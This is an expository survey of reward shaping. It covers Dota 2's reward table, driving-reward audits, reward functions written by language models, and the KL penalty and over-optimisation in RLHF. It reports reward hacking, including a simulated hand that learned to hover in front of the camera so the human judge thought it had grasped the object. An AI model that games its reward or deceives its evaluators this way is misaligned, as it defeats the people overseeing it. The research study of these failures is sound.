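Popov and colleagues also found a way to do without the shaping terms. They had a previously trained controller perform the task for a random number of steps before the learning program took over, so some episodes began just before the bricks came together. From these starting positions, the reward for stacking alone was enough, and all the programs learned the full task within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. Learning had taken up to ten times as long with the composite reward and the ordinary starting position.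 The method needs a controller that can already do at least part of the task, although a person could guide the arm instead.

The trained programs stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions. A year later, *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018) reported that a real robot arm had learned to stack Lego blocks in under two hours. The arm started with the block already in its grip, so it didn't need a reward for grasping.

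### Dota 2 and its table of rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy a structure called the ancient in each other's base. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game takes about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by playing against current and earlier versions of itself for ten months. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public, with a restricted choice of heroes and items.

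A game contains about 20,000 decisions, and a reward for winning comes only after the last one. The designers added rewards for things that experienced players generally consider good. The table lists the main ones, with gold and experience converted to units of 1,000.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
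| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | The hero who gains them |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The penalty for killing an enemy only reduces the total reward for the kill, because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience.

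Before discounting, a single barracks or 1,000 gold was worth more than winning. Discounting reduced the value of a win further. In the team's smaller experiments, the discount factor was about 0.9993 per step, with 7.5 steps per second. At the start of a game, a win ten minutes away was therefore worth about 0.2 points, roughly as much as 35 gold. The team lengthened the horizon during the main training run, and by the end the same win was worth about 2.4 points.

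Berner and colleagues wrote that they had modelled the reward "loosely after potential-based shaping functions" but that the guarantees didn't apply. Some of the terms are close to potential-based. A hero that loses health also loses the reward it got for gaining that health, apart from the effects of discounting. But a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold, so it can collect gold, spend it and collect more, getting a reward each time.

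### How the designers adjusted the rewards

The first adjustment made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both sides gains 1,000 gold, each one earns 6 − 6 = 0 points. OpenAI (2018) explained in a progress report that this kept the programs from finding situations in which both teams gain. In self-play, two copies of the same program could otherwise both collect gold and leave each other alone.

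The second adjustment multiplied every reward except the one for the game's result by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful during a game and earn rewards faster, so without this reduction the program would have learned mostly from the late stages. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth about 1.3 points and the win was still worth 5.

The third adjustment dealt with teamwork. If each hero receives only its own reward, it has no reason to help a teammate. If all five share every reward equally, each hero receives credit for actions that it had nothing to do with, which makes learning slower. This is the problem that Matarić's robots had in their crowded pen. The designers mixed the two kinds of reward with a number τ, which they called *team spirit*:

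final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero earns 10 points and the other four earn nothing, for an average of 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 points and each of the others 0.6. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. The total is 10 both times. In the main run, τ rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. A smaller experiment supported starting low, since beginner agents learned fastest with τ = 0 and somewhat better ones with 0.5. Berner and colleagues expected a value of 1 to be best late in training, but they didn't test this. Irpan (2018), a researcher who followed the project, at first found it interesting that a single number was enough to produce teamwork, but less so on reflection.

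### Training on wins and losses alone

When OpenAI presented an earlier program for one-against-one games, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that its reward was shaped, and thought that learning from wins and losses alone was barely possible. OpenAI did train the program with a reward only for the result, but it learned about ten times more slowly than with shaping. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, the level of a semi-professional, while the best shaped version reached 90. TrueSkill calculates a player's strength from the results of its games.

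Berner and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a small training run on the five-player game. The program trained without the added rewards reached a rating of 155, compared with about 105 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. It played the opening less well than the program trained with shaped rewards, but had learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game.

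The comparison shows that shaping made learning much faster. But the sparse run was far too small to show whether a program trained only to win would eventually have played better, which matters most for judging side effects. The sparse run also had a horizon of an hour instead of three minutes. It probably needed the longer horizon, since discounting would otherwise have reduced the reward for winning to almost nothing for most of the game.

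### Why the unsafe rewards did so little visible harm

The heroes did pick up some habits from the added rewards. At one stage, all five stayed together in one of the three lanes that connect the bases and fought whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. In response, the designers added another shaping term that assigned heroes to lanes during training and deducted 0.15 points for every second in the wrong one. A later experiment suggested that this term had hardly been necessary.

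The finished Dota 2 program seems to have had no flaw as bad as the boat's circling in the lagoon, probably in part because it faced an opponent. The boat could keep circling because nobody took points away from it. A hero who collects gold in a quiet corner gives the enemy time to destroy towers, and each lost tower reduces the reward for the hero's team. In self-play, the enemy also keeps getting better at using that time.

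The zero-sum adjustment helps with this but doesn't make the reward safe. A team that collects gold faster than its enemy earns a net positive reward for as long as the game lasts, so it could gain by delaying its victory. The reduction over time may have helped here. If each hero on the leading team gains 100 gold a minute more than the enemy, that lead is worth at most about 2.5 points from the 30th minute on, even if the game never ends, compared with 5 for winning. With a lead of 300 gold a minute, the limit would be about 7.6 points, and only discounting would still favour finishing the game. The designers introduced the reduction for another reason, so if it prevented stalling, that was partly luck.

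Many of the rewards were also hard to earn without getting closer to winning. A team can destroy each tower only once, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly, and it has to break through the enemy's buildings to reach the ancient. The designers judged each version by the games it won rather than the reward it collected. A habit that lost games would have lowered a version's rating, and the designers had ten months to notice it.

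These explanations are conjecture. Berner and colleagues reported no run without the zero-sum adjustment or without the reduction over time, so their results don't show which of these features mattered. The program could evidently learn to play well despite some errors in its reward. OpenAI found that the version that beat amateur teams had trained with a bug that gave heroes a large penalty for reaching level 25.

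There is also direct evidence that the program could win more often without earning more shaped reward. While looking into another problem, a member of the team found that replacing 128 of the program's learned numbers with zeros made it win about 55% of its games against the unchanged version, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training had never produced this improvement because the shaped reward barely changed. The program was good enough to beat the world champions, but the added rewards may still have kept it from playing as well as it could.

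### Sparse rewards, temporary rewards and human judgement

Around the same time, researchers developed ways to rely less on permanent hand-written rewards. One was to keep the reward sparse and learn more from each failure. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presented this method as a way to avoid complicated reward engineering. Suppose a robot arm has to slide a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B. Every step earns −1, so the episode gives the program almost no information. The method stores the episode a second time with B as the goal, so the final step counts as a success. The program receives the goal as part of its input, so it learns how to reach B and, after enough episodes, how to reach A.

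Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated arm in this way to push, slide and pick up objects, rewarding it only for completing the task, and then ran the trained policy on a physical robot. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) adopted the method, partly because a shaped reward may bias the policy towards "less optimal behaviours". According to *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (Roldan Sanchez, 2022), researchers generally prefer rewards at every step because they carry more information, but often use sparse rewards for robot arms because rewards at every step are hard to define. Relabelling works best when any place the robot reaches could have been the goal, and it's less clear how to apply it to a lost game of Dota 2.

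Other researchers kept the shaping term but removed it during training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated bodies to wrestle, to race and to take penalty kicks against each other. The winner received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but a body that can't yet walk will almost never win by chance. They therefore added a reward s at every step for such things as moving forward and standing up, and combined it with the reward R for the result:

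reward at step t = α × s + (1 − α) × R, with R counted only on the last step

The weight α falls linearly from 1 to 0. When α is 0.5, a win is worth 500 points and the rewards for standing and walking count half. In a typical run, α reached zero after 10–15% of the training, and after that the programs learned only from results. Bansal and colleagues took the added rewards from earlier work without tuning their weights. They wanted skills such as ducking and tackling to come from the competition, and none of the added rewards were for those skills.

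Later projects used similar schedules. *CompetEvo* (2024) reduced its added rewards to zero in the same way. *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023) trained programs for a game in which the side with more city tiles wins, and changed the reward in three phases. The programs first received hand-made rewards for basic skills. In the second phase, they received a reward at the end of the game equal to the square root of the difference in tiles, so winning by nine tiles was worth 3 points and winning by one tile was worth 1. In the final phase, they received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. OpenAI Five's rewards, by contrast, shrank during each game, but its designers kept them throughout training, with minor changes.

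Once the weight reaches zero, the shaping term no longer affects which policy is best. But the program may keep habits it learned earlier, as can also happen with PIES, which fades out advice in the same way.

The remaining approach was to let people judge the behaviour, as OpenAI had suggested after the boat race. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), trained a second network to predict reward from people's comparisons of the program's behaviour. In their Atari experiments, they blacked out the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added expert demonstrations. Their programs, trained without the games' scores, did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games and better than people in two.

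Ibarz and colleagues also reported cases of reward hacking. In Christiano and colleagues' work, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it looked to the human judge as if it had succeeded. A learned reward replaces the base reward, so there is no shaping term to remove when the learned reward turns out to be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues suggest correcting the reward with more human feedback, which works only if the judges can see whether the hand has grasped the object.

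## Errors found in driving rewards and in rewards written by language models

People discovered the circling boat and the flipped brick by watching the trained programs. A designer can also look for faults before training by working out which behaviour earns the most reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) checked reward functions from published research on self-driving cars this way and found faults in every one they examined closely. Researchers have since asked language models to write reward functions, and some of these contain the same mistakes people made in the 1990s.

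### Eight checks for a driving reward

Knox and colleagues, who first circulated their study in 2021, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They included all 13 papers they could find from leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and six from respected venues that focus more on driving. They arbitrarily picked ten of the 19 for closer study, wrote to the researchers to fill gaps in the published descriptions, and then applied eight checks.

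| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong preferences | A higher return for an outcome that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 failed |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Tolerance of a crash rate that people wouldn't accept | 9 of 9 failed |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained programs that the reward encourages | One mild case |
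| Missing attributes | Something important that has no effect on the reward | 10 of 10 failed |
| Redundant attributes | An outcome that the reward counts twice | No count |
| Trial and error | Changes to the reward until training gives good results | 8 of 8 did this |
| Incomplete description | A paper that omits part of the task, such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 failed |

The totals differ because some checks needed information that only some of the researchers supplied. Failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last three only gives a warning. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) had earlier counted a missing attribute as only a warning. The check for missing attributes is also the most subjective, because it depends on a list of eight things that a driving reward should cover, including fuel, the law and the passengers'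 experience.

Knox and colleagues call shaping "safe" if it has some guarantee that it won't harm learning, usually policy invariance. The word doesn't refer to road safety, and a car may drive well or crash whether or not its shaping is safe in this sense. A reviewer applies the check by identifying any shaping, then asking whether the designers followed a method with a known guarantee or gave a persuasive argument of their own.

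The shaping terms in the 13 papers rewarded behaviour such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, and keeping away from other vehicles. One paper penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from the reward that defined the task, and none discussed a guarantee. One of the eight reported a side effect, the mild loophole in the table. In a racing game, its cars kept to the middle of the track even when another line would have been better.

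Without a separate base reward, nobody can check whether a shaping term has changed the best policy. Dorigo and Colombetti's earlier robots had the same problem. Most of the eight papers also judged their trained cars by measures other than return. If a car crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether it had failed to learn or the reward had penalized crashes too little.

### How many crashes a reward allows

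For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher return.

One of the ten rewards they studied came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost at most 0.00002 points for collision damage. Smaller terms covered its speed and any overlap with the pavement or the opposite lane. A collision ended the episode. If we ignore the smaller terms, the returns on a route of 1 kilometre are:

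- 0 points for staying parked
- 499.99998 points for crashing halfway
- 1,000 points for arriving

The penalty for the worst possible damage equals the reward for two hundredths of a millimetre of progress. A car that crashes halfway also loses the 500 points it could have earned on the rest of the route, but it would lose the same amount by stopping there without hitting anything.

The third check asks how often a car can crash before driving becomes worse than staying parked. Knox and colleagues look for the share of successful trips, p, at which both choices have the same expected return:

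G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the undiscounted return. They then convert p into a distance between crashes. If a car earns 1 point per metre and loses C points per crash, it breaks even with a parked car, which earns nothing, when it drives C metres per crash. With CARLA's penalty, the car would have to crash every 0.02 millimetres before staying parked became the better choice. No car can crash that often, so driving earns more than staying parked even if every trip ends in a collision. To require 100,000 kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to set the penalty at 100 million points.

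None of the nine rewards required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated such a driver would and still count as acceptable under the strictest reward. One of the nine was the racing game's reward, which they said should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

These figures describe the rewards, not how the trained cars drive. A program that can drive perfectly still earns the most by reaching its destination, so a reward that tolerates crashes does harm mainly when the program has to choose between a risky trip and no trip. Most of the papers used discounting, which would change the distances, but a crash would still score higher than parking under CARLA's reward.

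Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a penalty of 100 million points it would learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating the low penalty as temporary shaping and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Bansal and colleagues similarly phased out their wrestlers' added rewards.

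A correct crash penalty would not settle other parts of the base reward. Suppose one car always stops halfway to its destination, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both earn the same average reward for progress, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. They proposed expressing every outcome in money, since government agencies already put a price on small risks of death. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues didn't offer a complete reward function of this kind.

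### Tuning a reward until training works

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the program drove well enough. This may explain why the audit found no dramatic loopholes. A designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward, but may not notice a subtler fault.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how designing a reward by trial and error affects the result. In a survey of 24 experienced practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way. Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best program they could for a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. The experts chose the learning algorithm, its settings and the reward.

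The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The program is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and has to return to the water to drink. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. This score could serve as the reward, but many programs learn faster with an added reward for not being thirsty.

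The experts made two kinds of mistake:

- 68% chose a reward that was *overfitted* to their algorithm or its settings. It worked well with their own choice, but another reward would have worked better across a wider range.
- 53% wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they wanted.

Booth and colleagues also tested overfitting without people, using a set of 5,196 reward functions for the same kind of task. They ranked the functions by how well programs trained with them scored, then changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm and ranked them again. The new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A designer who keeps whichever reward gives the best training run is therefore partly choosing a reward that suits one algorithm. Comparing two algorithms can also be unfair if the designer tuned the reward with only one of them.

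The misstated tasks, by contrast, arose because the experts tended to score how good each situation was, while a learning program maximises the sum of the scores over time. Suppose an expert gives −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for having eaten. These scores seem to be in the right order, but if the food is six steps from the water, the best policy is to stay by the water and never eat. A program that stays there and keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time, so it earns roughly 0.35 points per step. A program that walks back and forth to eat spends so long walking while thirsty that it earns less than 0.2. If the food is only three steps away, eating earns over 0.4 points per step and the reward works as intended.

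Trial and error can miss such a fault because the designer sees only what the program learned, which may not be the best policy for the reward. A program looks like a success if it learns to eat before it learns that staying by the water brings more reward. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward, which would give the program more time to find the higher-reward behaviour. Hungry Thirsty is simple enough to check by calculation, yet over half the experts got it wrong, though they might have taken more care on their own projects.

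### Language models as reward writers

In 2023, a system called Eureka automated much of this trial and error. It used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions as code, according to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It tested hundreds of candidates in parallel in simulators and used evolutionary search to find better ones.

Wang and colleagues built a version that needs fewer resources and studied how its rewards fail. Their language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 in the main experiments, receives a description of the task and writes a function that calculates the reward for each step. A program trains on this reward for a short trial, 500 episodes in the grid worlds. If the program rarely succeeds, the language model receives the reward function it wrote, the results and a warning about likely faults, and writes a new version. After at most three rounds,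 a new program trains on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

They tested the method on nine grid worlds and four simulated robots. The table gives success rates in five of the grid worlds, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Model's first reward | Reward after revision | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door and reach a goal, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
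| The same task, larger grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor, a search along a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a room while avoiding lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Find a goal among four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The added rewards helped most in tasks where a program had to complete several steps in order and almost never succeeded by chance. In the last two tasks, programs did best without shaping.

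Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the first reward functions and a third, rarer one. They called one of the common faults *reward flooding*, in which small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing. In the larger key-and-door task, one function gave 0.02 points for each step forward. If reaching the goal is worth 1 point, 50 steps forward earn as much. The program learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported similar circling by their bicycle 28 years earlier.

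The second fault was that the language model got details of the software wrong, such as which number stands for which action. These errors stopped when Wang and colleagues gave the model a complete description of the interface. The third fault was a shaping term too weak to guide the program.

In the larger key-and-door task, success rates varied far more with the choice of reward function than with chance differences between training runs. When Wang and colleagues trained ten programs on one reward function, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points when they used ten different functions written by the same language model.

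It's less clear that revision itself produced the gains in the table. When the language model revised its code, it also received a list of common mistakes that it didn't have when it wrote the first version. In KeyCorridor, revision without any mention of these mistakes gave a success rate of 11.5%. Adding the list, but no diagnosis of the current reward, raised the rate to 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave the language model the list and the full interface description from the start, and compared the first and revised rewards in two tasks with three different models. With Claude Opus 5, revision raised success in KeyCorridor from 84.2% to 99.9%, but with Haiku, success fell from 52.1% to 46.5%. None of the six differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Warning the model about known faults in advance may therefore account for much of the improvement.

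The automatic diagnosis also raised false alarms. It warned of reward hacking whenever a program earned a high reward but had a success rate below 20%. Two of the simulated robots only had to run or hop forward, and their tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero. The warning appeared in every round for these robots, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot scored 525, compared with 882 for one trained on the original reward for the same total number of episodes.

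Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards "carry no policy-invariance guarantee". The language model doesn't have to write the reward as a difference in potential, and it may add other terms, such as penalties for standing still. A bonus that a program can collect only once prevents endless repetition, but it can still change which route is best. Choosing rewards by success rate catches some of these faults but, as with the human experts, it tests only the behaviour that a particular learning algorithm found.

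### Letting a model supply only the potential

A language model can't change the best policy if it supplies only the potentials and fixed code turns them into rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes this for a system in which a language model also divides the task into subgoals. The potential is the model's score, from 0 to 1, of how close the program is to its current subgoal. The paper offers a proof of invariance and a calculation for a three-state task, in which the best policy stayed the same even when the potentials were 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards.

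The proof has a gap when the subgoal changes. Suppose a program's score for "get the key" rises from 0.2 to 1 when it reaches the key. The same state scores only 0.3 for the next subgoal, "unlock the door". Without discounting, the program gains 0.8 points for reaching the key, but the next shaping reward subtracts 0.3 instead of 1. The remaining 0.7 points are a bonus for completing the subgoal, so the rewards along the route no longer cancel. The designer could fix this by using the new subgoal's score when the program enters the state, as Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials requires. The three-state calculation couldn't reveal the problem because each state had a fixed potential.

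The paper's only training experiment tested the subgoals without the shaping. Programs with the language model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary programs, but with three runs each, the difference could easily be due to chance. The subgoals also could not have helped, because the model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again", which the software never recognised as completed, so every program stayed on its first subgoal.

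Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, did test the shaping in training. Their method uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to compare two pictures of a simulated robot and judge which is closer to the goal. A second network learns from these judgements to score any picture, and the score serves as the potential. The potential is zero in final states, as the guarantee requires. When the network improves, the method recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored steps so old and new potentials don't mix.

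Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five training runs for each method. They compared their method with the base reward alone and with an earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the base reward. For every method, they measured the return from the base reward alone, which gave 1 point for each step with the object in its goal position.

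In five of the tasks, the vision-language model's judgements were correct 55% to 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same picture. Potential-based shaping sped up learning in all five. Adding the score directly worked about as well in two but interfered with learning in the other three, where programs converged on poor policies. In the remaining two tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, the judgements were no better than chance and the shaping helped only slightly.

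Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program that answered correctly a set share of the time, and trained 20 robots on the door task at each accuracy level. Learning sped up clearly once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, the robots learned more slowly at first than those without shaping. But even robots that received only wrong answers learned to open the door and eventually did better than robots trained on the base reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading potentials still made the robots explore more.

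These results are consistent with the theorem, but the simulator supplied a correct base reward in every task. The designers in the driving papers had never stated a base reward separately, and potentials supplied by a vision-language model can't substitute for one.

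## The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point

People who train language models usually keep the base reward separate from the shaping, unlike the designers of the driving rewards. The base reward is a score for the finished answer, and the main added term is a penalty for departing from the model that training started with. This penalty changes the best policy, as its designers intended.

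### Text as a reinforcement learning task

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which gives every possible next token a probability. The episode ends when the model finishes its answer.

No simple formula can separate good answers from bad ones, so designers learn the base reward from people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari games. For language models, this method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A second network, the *reward model*, learns from the comparisons to score answers to a prompt, and the language model trains on those scores.

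In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2, an early language model, and asked people to choose among four continuations of a text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In its reward model, the gap between two summaries' scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. The predicted rate is 73% for a gap of 1 point and 95% for a gap of 3 points. Only the gaps matter, so adding 100 to every score would fit people's choices equally well.

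The reward model scores only complete summaries, so the base reward is zero at every token except the last. The training used no discounting.

### A deduction at every token

Ziegler and colleagues kept a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the *reference model*, and trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The trained model gives y the probability π(y|x), and the reference model gives it ρ(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The KL is zero only if the two models give every answer the same probability.

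An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model receives the score at the end of the answer and the penalty is divided among the tokens. Suppose β is 0.1 and the model writes a token that it gave probability 0.8 and the reference model gave 0.2. The deduction is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. If the model had given the token probability 0.1 instead, it would have gained about 0.07. On average the deductions outweigh the gains, because the model most often writes tokens whose probability it has raised.

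The 1999 theorem doesn't cover this penalty, because the same token in the same place costs more or less as the trained model changes.

Part of the penalty nevertheless looks potential-based. The penalty adds two terms to the reward. The first, β log ρ, favors text with high probability under the reference model, and the second, −β log π, favors spreading probability over more choices. The first term depends only on the text and equals the change in a potential, Φ = β log ρ(text so far). But the finished answer keeps its potential, which breaks Grześ's rule that endings need a potential of zero. Following the rule would cancel the first term's total on the last token, so the term would no longer favor likely answers.

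The same holds for any reward that depends only on the text. A given text can be produced in only one way, by writing its tokens in order, so without discounting, the running total of any such reward serves as a potential function. As with exploration bonuses, this form alone does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. That depends on the potential of the finished answer.

*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) describes a method that adds a small network's score for the answer to the reward model's score, and writes the addition as a sum of potential differences over the tokens. Because this sum depends only on the first and last states, Chu concludes that it doesn't depend on the policy. But the last state is the answer the model chose to write, and Chu doesn't set its potential to zero, so the sum does depend on the policy.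 The added score is in effect a second reward model, trained to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It may be useful, since the win rate on one benchmark rose from 84.3% to 90.8% with a common training algorithm, though Chu tested only one 8-billion-parameter model. The theorem about potential-based shaping doesn't explain that gain, because a potential-based term would have added the same total to every answer to a prompt.

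### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

To find them, multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of the results over all answers. Dividing by Z gives a set of probabilities:

π\*(y) = ρ(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π\*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β log Z. If we put this into the sum above, ρ cancels, leaving

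β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π\*(y) )

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Ziegler and colleagues used this formula in 2019, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similar short proof.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, their weights are 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the better answer gets a probability of 0.74/1.64, or about 45%.

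| β | Share of the better answer under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% |

Without a penalty, the model does best by always giving the better answer. At β = 0.5, that policy scores 1 point and loses 0.5 × log 10 = 1.15 to the penalty, for a total of −0.15. The unchanged reference model totals 0.1. The best policy under the penalty totals 0.25 and gives the worse answer more than half the time, so the penalty has changed the optimum. Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

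### What the penalty was for

According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the penalty is meant to encourage the model to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of answer, and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, focus on how the penalty preserves variety in the model's output. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or splits it among texts that tie. This would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, so it isn't reward hacking. They interpret the formula for π\* as Bayesian inference, in which the reference model is the starting belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training,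 because the penalty accounts for its success. They concede that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments and gives little help in choosing settings such as β.

In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. The penalty was therefore also part of the task. By the test used for the corridor robot, it belongs to the base reward, because without it the model could earn the full score with text that nobody wanted.

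Runs with the same β sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update when the KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. The target for cheerful text was 10. At that distance, the trained model typically assigns its own answers about 22,000 times the probability that the reference model does.

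The penalty could keep text fluent without making it good. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but kept the model close to natural language. Raters were following instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model learned to write only those, fluently and regardless of the opening text. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished.

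The penalty also couldn't correct mistakes by the people who supplied the comparisons. In the summarising experiments, the trained model copied whole sentences from its source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. The labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copied text because that was quick, in which case the reward model had correctly learned a preference that came from the labellers' shortcut.

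### When the score rises and the answers get worse

The reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training favours the answers it scores highly, including those it scores too highly. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* trained policies with different values of the penalty weight β and had people compare their summaries with the reference summaries. A little training against the reward model improved the summaries, but further training made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

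Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people. Its choices served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then trained a language model on a proxy's scores and checked its answers with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, the gold score followed

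gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score peaks at a KL of about 20 and is back at its starting level by about 148. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely learned anything.

For the gold score to fall, the proxies must have had errors that got worse as the answers moved away from the starting model, or errors that were occasionally very large. If the proxy score were the gold score plus well-behaved random error, part of the training would only increase the error, but the gold score would still rise.

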